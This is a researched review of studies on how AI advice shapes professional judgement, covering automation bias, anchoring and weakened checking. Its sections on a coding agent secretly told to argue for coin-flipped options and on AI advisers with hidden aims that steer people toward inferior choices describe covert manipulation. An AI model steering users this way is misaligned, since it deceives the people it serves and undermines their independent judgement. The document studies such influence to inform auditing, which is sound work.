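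Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either other people or an algorithm. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. The same preference appeared when people predicted song rankings and romantic attraction. The 119 academic researchers asked to predict the romantic attraction result expected people to prefer human advice.

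Differences between the experiments explain most of the conflict. In the 2015 study, participants who saw the algorithm make errors turned against it, while those who had seen no results chose it more often than the human forecast. Logg's participants saw no errors. They also compared an algorithm with other people, whereas many of Dietvorst's chose between an algorithm and their own judgement. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was one's own estimate. Expertise mattered too. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. An experienced caseworker who has watched a tool fail is therefore likely to resist its advice, while a new colleague who has not seen it fail is likely to favour it.

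Later reviews support the view that neither aversion to AI nor a preference for it is general. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. Many professional decisions probably fall between these conditions. A benefits claimant, for example, may want both consistent arithmetic and someone who understands an unusual illness. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a slight average aversion among consumers, which varied with the field and with what researchers called the AI.

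Professionals sometimes give AI too little weight. In the main part of the Danish experiment, 372 doctors estimated the chance of infection in six imaginary patients before and after seeing a test result. Each doctor was randomly assigned to see either dipstick results or AI results. The dipstick results moved their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI results moved them 41% less. About a third of the doctors who saw AI results barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. Doctors were already familiar with dipsticks, so some of this caution may have been about using a new tool rather than about AI. However, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) also found that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions.

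*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested deference more directly, in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI system. The suggested mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from a list showing which answers were right.

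The AI label made the harsh mark harder for teachers to correct, but not the lenient one. If teachers simply deferred to machines, it should have done both. With the harsh mark, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from the AI, a raw gap of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the label at 0.30 points, or 22%. With the lenient mark, teachers ended slightly closer to the fair mark under the AI label, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with the label bringing teachers 0.6 points closer or taking them 0.4 points further away.

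The reason for the asymmetry is unclear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes a grader seem competent, and they attribute much of the effect to teachers crediting the harsh AI with more ability than the harsh colleague. But they also report that teachers rated the colleague as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers' willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, so teachers can leave an AI's harsh mark partly in place even when they are sceptical of AI grading.

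The experiment measures how much the label adds to the effect of a suggestion. No group graded the work without a suggested mark, so the experiment does not show how much the suggested 5 influenced the teachers. Both groups stayed well over a point from a fair mark, which they could have read off the list, so the suggestion may have mattered more than its source.

### Giving up "I don't know"

An output can also affect whether people answer at all. An unsure professional can often ask for more documents or refer the case to someone else, but an answer already on the screen may make this seem unnecessary.

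*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the language model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The second experiment used stored wrong answers to rule out technical failures, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

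People with AI gave more answers but got fewer right. Across the experiments without payment for accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They consulted the AI less and were more accurate, but still rarely declined. In the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, they declined 8% of the time with AI and 41% without it. In the last experiment, which displayed the AI's answer automatically, participants declined 7% of the time with payment and 1% without.

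Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Someone who has found that AI usually gets such facts right could reasonably copy its answer, particularly when there is no penalty for being wrong. Newer models often answered most of these questions correctly. The experiments do show that people failed to notice when their usual source had become unreliable, and that their confidence rose anyway.

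The studies also compared AI advice with no advice, so they cannot show that the effect is specific to AI. A confident wrong answer from a colleague might have reduced "I don't know" answers just as much. The studies did not test advice that was usually right, which most professionals would expect from a tool at work.

### Three sources of authority

People may accept an output because it seems objective, because it is well written, or because their employer has endorsed the tool. Several of these reasons can apply at once, but each needs a different test.

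Outputs seem objective because of what people believe about machines. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* describes the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that an algorithm is accurate or unbiased. Experiments can isolate this effect by changing the label on identical advice, as Logg and Goulas did. The effect may be strongest for a bare number, because nothing on the screen shows the choices behind it. It is not automatic, though. Danish doctors who used the AI's results tended to mention its accuracy or the amount of data behind it, while those who ignored the results more often mentioned general scepticism or a lack of transparency.

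Fluent, confident wording can persuade people whatever they believe about its source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 people messages about public policies under different labels (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*). The messages moved views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*). Most participants believed the label, so they had not overlooked it. Telling an officer that software drafted a refusal letter may therefore do little to make the letter less persuasive.

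Wording is a poor guide to accuracy because language models do not automatically signal doubt. UC Irvine (2025) reports experiments by its researchers in which people misjudged how reliable AI answers were. Fluency might also explain the results of the film experiments, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not separate it from trust in AI or the convenience of having an answer ready. Comparing a fluent answer with a terse one would help, as would displaying the system's confidence, though such displays raise other problems.

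An employer's endorsement adds a third kind of authority. When a hospital buys a tool, builds it into the patient record and trains staff to use it, a doctor may reasonably infer that somebody has checked it. The doctor may also follow an output without believing it, to avoid blame for departing from it. Yet Huang and colleagues asked all the doctors who saw AI results to assume that the tool had clinical approval, and about a third still ignored it. Approval in a survey is weaker than a manager's instruction, however, and because every doctor in that group received the same description, the experiment cannot show what the approval added. Goulas and colleagues did not test institutional framing either. An employer could measure the effect during a pilot by showing staff identical outputs and randomly varying whether the screen shows that management has approved the tool.

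## How a suggestion shifts a judgement, noticed or not

The Greek teachers' marks suggest that a number can shift a judgement towards it, whatever people believe about its source. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, known as anchoring, in 1974.

### From a random number to useful advice

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. On their account, people start from the number, adjust in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon, so those who start at 65 end higher than those who start at 10.

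Knowing a subject does not reliably protect people from the influence of a suggestion. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet they anchored on the prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

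A listing price normally carries some information, which the number on a rigged wheel does not. The output of a decision-support system usually carries a good deal, so moving towards it is often the right thing to do. Suppose a pathologist and a program both estimate a percentage, neither errs systematically in one direction, and their errors are unrelated. If P is the pathologist's typical error (the standard deviation) and A is the program's, the most accurate combination gives the program this weight:

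best weight on the advice = P² / (P² + A²)

When the pathologist and the program are equally accurate, the best weight for the program's estimate is 0.5, and moving halfway towards it cuts the pathologist's typical error by about 29%. When the program's errors are twice as large, the best weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A pathologist who still moves halfway has a typical error about 12% larger than with no advice.

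*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites the same benchmark of moving about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice. It adds that people typically move only about 30% of the way, so the more common fault is to use advice too little. Moving towards an output becomes a bias when a person gives it more weight than the available evidence about its accuracy justifies. The wheel is the extreme case, because a random number deserves no weight. At work, a more realistic sign of bias would be that someone still moves towards a poor output when they have the means to see that it is poor.

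### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues looked for this effect in the routine task of estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. The estimate matters because a genetic test works only if enough of the sample's DNA comes from the tumour. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates 35% when the true figure is 15%, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

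The 28 participants included 25 pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI was a working cell detector, and its errors were not staged. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

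The AI made the experts more accurate overall. Without the countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

To measure the AI's influence, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw 40% would end near 29%, crossing the 25% line. As an average, 0.44 looks sensible because the two estimates were about equally good. The AI's was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 readings and further from it in 234.

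In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, the expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong answer in 29 readings and made a right answer wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues count these 38 as automation bias, a rate of 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% range that the review by Goddard and colleagues gives for other medical tasks. The 7% is a share of all readings, so the rate among those where the expert had been right and the AI wrong must be higher.

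Average error fell even though harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29. Any movement towards the truth reduces average error, but a switch is counted only when an estimate crosses the threshold. A laboratory that uses the estimate to decide whether to run a sequencing test should probably give more weight to the switches. But the difference in their numbers could easily be due to chance, so it does not establish that the AI made decisions at the threshold worse.

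Time pressure increased the weight given to the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 readings both with and without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is suggestive at best. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure of a long day's queue.

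More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands, from under five years to over 15, though only two participants were in the lowest band. Reliance was higher when experts felt confident while using the AI, and their confidence rose on average after its estimate appeared. The data cannot show whether confidence led people to follow the AI or whether matching its estimate made them confident.

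The study had no control group that judged the images twice without AI, which weakens most of these figures. Pathologists vary a good deal on this task, so some of the 38 harmful switches would probably have happened anyway. A second unaided estimate would also tend to resemble the AI's when the AI was accurate, because both come from the same image. The weight of 0.44 therefore probably overstates the AI's influence.

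The most convincing evidence comes from the 234 readings in which the AI was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate. Experts who looked again without seeing the AI's estimate would have had little reason to move towards it, yet the AI's weight was still 0.30. When the AI was closer to the truth, its weight was 0.74. That gap may partly reflect skill in recognising good advice, but part of it would appear even in experts who ignored the AI, since a person whose first estimate was far off is likely to come closer on a second attempt.

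### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Many professional choices, unlike an estimate of the share of tumour cells in an image, have several defensible answers. People who work with AI agents tend to assume that they still make those choices themselves. The agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence, as described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption at Anthropic, the company that makes the agent.

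Fifty analysts with training in causal inference, the estimation of what a programme caused, worked with the coding agent Claude Code. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a paid advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service or stop it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, sets out the four choices that each analyst had to make on the way:

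- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare how farms changed after enrolling, or compare enrolled and other farms directly with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give large producers more weight

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

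For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and a hidden instruction told the agent to argue for it. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had to stay honest, which meant it could not distort the data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts did not know the agent had an assigned preference.

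Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The difference between the two arms of the trial is more informative, and the same subtraction measures influence when no right answer exists. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody reacted against the agent, 72% of the choices depended on which option it favoured. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent's option by chance, bringing the total to 86%.

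| What the agent's preference affected | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option the analyst took on the four analytical choices | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Whether the analyst gave up a side already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |
| Whether the recommendation conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Which final recommendation the analyst made | +17 | 0.069 |

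KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, states that 60% of analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed with them. The 53-point effect implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed. These figures probably rest on few choices, because the agent stated its preference first, with arguments, in 77% of all choices. In those cases, the analyst may not have had a view for the agent to overturn.

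The effect on the final recommendation was 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069) and is compatible with anything from roughly no effect to about 35 points. By that stage, analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which may have left the agent less to argue about. But the agent had already helped to produce the estimate. In an unplanned analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An organisation that checks only whether staff follow an AI's final recommendation would miss most of this influence.

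The agent did not need to deceive the analysts. It argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other, and the analysts often did not ask. According to KIberblick, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the choices. They could not have known that the agent's preference carried no information, and it is hardly foolish to accept a reasonable option from an agent that has been reliable all morning, particularly when both options are defensible.

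Their work was also better in some respects. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes compared with 90. The comparison group had 11 analysts, so 55% means six people. 新智元 reports that this group chose to work without AI, so its members may have differed from the other analysts in skill or in how they work. Still, the gap is large and fits the pathologists' results. The same tool can reduce mistakes and also determine choices that its user was supposed to make.

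The trial was also limited to a single task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have shaped the plan. That seems unlikely to explain a gap of 72 points, but it is a reason for caution about the smaller effects.

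The most serious objection is that the trial may exaggerate how strongly a normal agent influences analysts, because normal agents have no secret instruction to argue for one side. But a normal agent does have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Assigning sides by coin flip spread the influence evenly across the options, whereas a built-in preference would push every analyst the same way. If ten teams reached the same conclusion with the same agent, their results might be mistaken for ten independent confirmations.

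Expertise seems to help with only some of this influence. IT之家 reports that none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably changed how far analysts followed the agent, although a trial of 50 people could detect only large differences. In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, even though they then completed less of the test. These results are compatible if expertise mainly helps people find errors, because there is no error to find when the agent recommends one of two sound methods.

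### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of them guessed that the agent's preferences had been assigned. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

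The evidence does not show that the analysts were deceiving themselves. A person who accepts a good argument can honestly give it as a reason, whoever made it first. Analysts also normally defend a method by its merits, and few would write that they measured yield per hectare because a colleague had suggested it. The standard arguments for a common statistical method are the same everywhere, so some analysts would have given them without the agent's help, though this is a less plausible explanation for the near-verbatim passages. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or simply went along.

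Whichever it was, the written reasons left out an important fact. If nobody reacted against the agent, 72 of the 86 choices that matched its preference (about five in six) would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently. The analysts' arguments were sound, but there were equally sound arguments for the other option, and the coin largely determined which ones the client would read.

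### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the analysts' trial, both options were reasonable. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and their colleagues tested what happens when the adviser recommends something worse for the user. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations about either money or emotions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Every situation had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

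Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned each participant to one of three AI advisers. One tried to help. Another had a hidden aim, set out in its instructions as a score: 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option, and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics. The two advisers with the hidden aim raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial situations and 20 in the emotional ones.

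The tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but they may have made the manipulative adviser easier to spot. In an earlier version of the paper, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the participants who mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. In the financial situations, none did so with the neutral adviser, 13% did with the adviser that had only a hidden aim, and 29% did with the one that also used tactics. Each group had only about 40 people, so these percentages are rough.

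Most participants nevertheless called the advisers helpful. In the financial situations, the share who did was 87% for the adviser with a hidden aim, 79% for the one with tactics, and 97.5% for the neutral one.

The participants were members of the public stating preferences about hypothetical purchases and quarrels. A doctor or benefits officer can judge advice against professional standards and often check it against a file. The advisers also had each participant's personality profile, which workplace tools normally lack. The experiment is better evidence about whether people notice an adviser's conflicting aim than about how far a professional would follow that adviser's advice.

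An AI tool can also influence people unnoticed without conversing with them. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports experiments with more than 2,500 people who wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Biased autocomplete suggestions moved the writers' own opinions towards the bias, and the writers did not notice. An officer who many times a day accepts the next few words a drafting tool suggests is in a similar position, though on narrower questions.

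### What an audit can learn from people's accounts

Many organisations check a system's influence by asking staff about it, and a satisfaction survey is the weakest way to do this. Participants gave an adviser that was working against them a helpfulness score of 87%, so the same score from a hospital's doctors would not show that a tool was working in their interests. The neutral adviser scored higher, but a hospital with one tool has no neutral version to compare it with.

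Asking staff directly whether the system influenced them is better, but reports of suspicion or influence are more informative than silence or denial. In the financial situations that Sabour and colleagues tested, everyone who voiced suspicion had one of the misaligned advisers, so a complaint of this kind deserves investigation. Most people with those advisers said nothing, so the absence of complaints means little. Similarly, it is useful to know that a caseworker changed an assessment after seeing the score, but the estate agents' denials show that a confident "no" may be weak evidence. People who deny an influence may be sincere, and some of them are right.

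Written reasons let a reviewer judge whether a decision is defensible, and a claimant or patient can challenge them, but they do not establish where the judgement came from. If the system generates text, decision-makers who must give reasons may simply repeat its arguments. A reviewer could search the reasons for phrases from the output. A close match would show that the decision-maker had read the output and used its wording, but not that the output changed the decision. The search would also miss a decision-maker who was persuaded but used different words.

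A search for errors will not find this kind of influence either. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) points out that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. Before signing an analysis, Turner expects to be able to explain why the choices fit the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. An auditor can ask a decision-maker for the same explanations. In the cooperative's case, an analyst who had considered the alternatives could say that measuring yield per unit of cost would have taken the estimate below the board's threshold. An analyst who had adopted the agent's choice without considering them could still repeat the case for yield per hectare, but would probably have to go back to the data to say how another measure would change the result.

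## Following wrong advice and missing what the system misses

The analysts at Anthropic chose between defensible options, so following the agent did not make them wrong. Many professional judgements have a right answer, however, and in those cases an output can lead a person into an error of commission or omission. A commission error occurs when the system's output is wrong and the person's check fails to catch it, while an omission error requires only that the system fail to flag a problem.

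A mark the system places on an X-ray is much easier to check than the absence of one, because the radiologist can look at one spot instead of searching the whole image. That full search is often the work the hospital hoped to save.

### Wrong suggestions

The best-known figures on commission errors come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, then wrong for 12 of the other 40.

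| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading came with a suggestion, so the drop from about 80% to 20% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If inexperienced readers would have rated half the images correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. Wrong advice from a person might have done similar harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

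*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnoses. The randomised trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

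Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. It also included no untrained physicians, so it does not show that the course was useless.

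Doctors did much better in an intensive-care simulation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommended doses, then set their own again. They also said whether they would stop a machine from giving the AI's doses automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

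Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a second opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. The nurse then followed a script to argue for one of the unsafe recommendations and persuaded two of the 38 doctors, both junior.

These errors were probably easier to catch than a wrong BI-RADS category. The doses were extreme, the doctors had just chosen their own, and the question about stopping the AI prompted them to look for danger. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking worked looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not look back at the monitor or the chart more than usual. This suggests that they recognised the problem from what they already knew.

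### Silence

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of omission errors among ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, again with marks from a commercial AI. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. When the readers worked alone, their median sensitivity for those 14 was 71%, so a typical reader could see most of them unaided. With the AI, it fell to 39%.

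Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues attribute the 32-point fall in sensitivity to less searching. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points a second, compared with 0.47 when they read alone. However, this 6% reduction seems small next to the fall in sensitivity.

Readers may also have noticed some of the tumours but dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. The results for healthy women fit this explanation. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so with the AI they recalled fewer women in both groups. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when working alone but only two marked with the AI, even though the AI had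 placed three marks on it. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the low scores may have reassured the readers much as an absence of marks would.

Some of the change may have had other causes, because all the readers worked alone first and nobody read the set twice without AI. Marks can also help. Hall (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists in which an AI increased the time they spent looking at lesions and improved a combined measure of accuracy by 4%.

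Staff who see one patient at a time are unlikely to notice how often a system fails to alert them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could see when an alert was false, but had no comparable sign when the model missed a case.

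### Why people check less as a system improves

Checking takes time, and it pays off only when the output is wrong. It is worthwhile if:

chance of a wrong output × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes a caseworker ten minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through takes five hours to put right. If one output in ten is wrong, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = 24 minutes of correction. If one in a hundred is wrong, it saves only 2.4 minutes, less than the ten it takes. The caseworker would sensibly stop checking once the error rate fell below about 4%. If errors mainly harm a patient or claimant, the decision-maker who has to do the checking may stop at a much higher error rate.

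People also learn from the results of their checks. If 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, someone who checks 50 of them perfectly has a 61% chance of finding no errors. Most people who do this will not have seen the system fail, so further checking will feel pointless.

Less checking does not always mean more errors overall. If 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and the caseworker catches 80% of them, 20 get through. If a better system makes 10 errors per 1,000 outputs and the caseworker catches only 20%, eight get through. But if the better system deteriorates to 100 errors per 1,000 and the caseworker still catches only 20%, 80 get through, four times as many as at the start.

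### Doctors listening with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice this kind of deterioration. The 48 participants were 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw them displayed as graphs, and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's recommendation. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

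Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants who first classified the recordings without the AI were about equally accurate in every block, so the recordings had not become harder. In the third block, the AI labelled three of the five normal recordings and three of the five abnormal ones as abnormal, so its labels gave no information about which were which. Participants were still less accurate with the AI than without it.

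Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

A simple calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of recordings and believes that the AI is right on 96%, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the chance that it is the doctor is:

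(0.25 × 0.96) / (0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.04) = 0.89

Given the instructions, it was therefore reasonable to defer to the AI in any single disagreement. The doctor could detect the fault only by counting disagreements. This doctor would agree with the AI on about seven of the first ten recordings and five or six of the next ten, a difference too small to notice. In the last block, the doctor would disagree with it on seven or eight recordings out of ten. If the AI were 96% accurate, seven or more disagreements would happen less than 1% of the time. A doctor who kept count would have had good reason to stop using the AI.

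Participants seem to have doubted themselves rather than the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although the answers were no less accurate. Average trust across both groups fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the AI went from almost always right to always wrong.

The researchers had expected that giving a first opinion would protect people from wrong advice. They randomly assigned half the participants to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, with the option to revise afterwards. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Overall, giving a first opinion did not improve accuracy. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who gave one were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Every switch to the AI's answer in that block replaced a correct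 classification with a wrong one. With 24 people in each group, though, the results are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for the first opinion to a 27-point disadvantage.

The last block also paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so Schlicker and colleagues cannot separate the effect of that mismatch from that of the wrong answers. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is also extreme, but real systems do change. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the data had shifted, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

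### Experience, workload and difficulty

In the mammography experiment, experience helped most when the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were then right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still misread over half of the images. In the intensive-care simulation, junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 83%, but juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. Including these requests, juniors caught 94% and seniors 91%. Access to a senior colleague may therefore make up for much of what a junior doctor lacks.

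Experience made no difference in the heart-sound study, and the NHS readers, despite their long experience, missed cancers that the system did not flag. Experience may protect people mainly when an output conflicts with something they can see or already know, and a missing flag creates no such conflict.

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about workload. Festor's doctors had no time pressure, and Schlicker's participants worked in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked. Other evidence suggests that these errors would be worse in a busy workplace. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, and the pathologists estimating tumour cells gave the AI more weight when a countdown was running.

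Preventing omission errors can add work. Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors set thresholds so that the AI misses as few cancers as possible, since readers can often dismiss false marks. But AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. A lower threshold produces more marks, which could leave readers less time to examine the unmarked areas.

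The difficulty of a task affects both how often people need help and how well they can check that help. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis because a doctor can check a marked spot quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on complex cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

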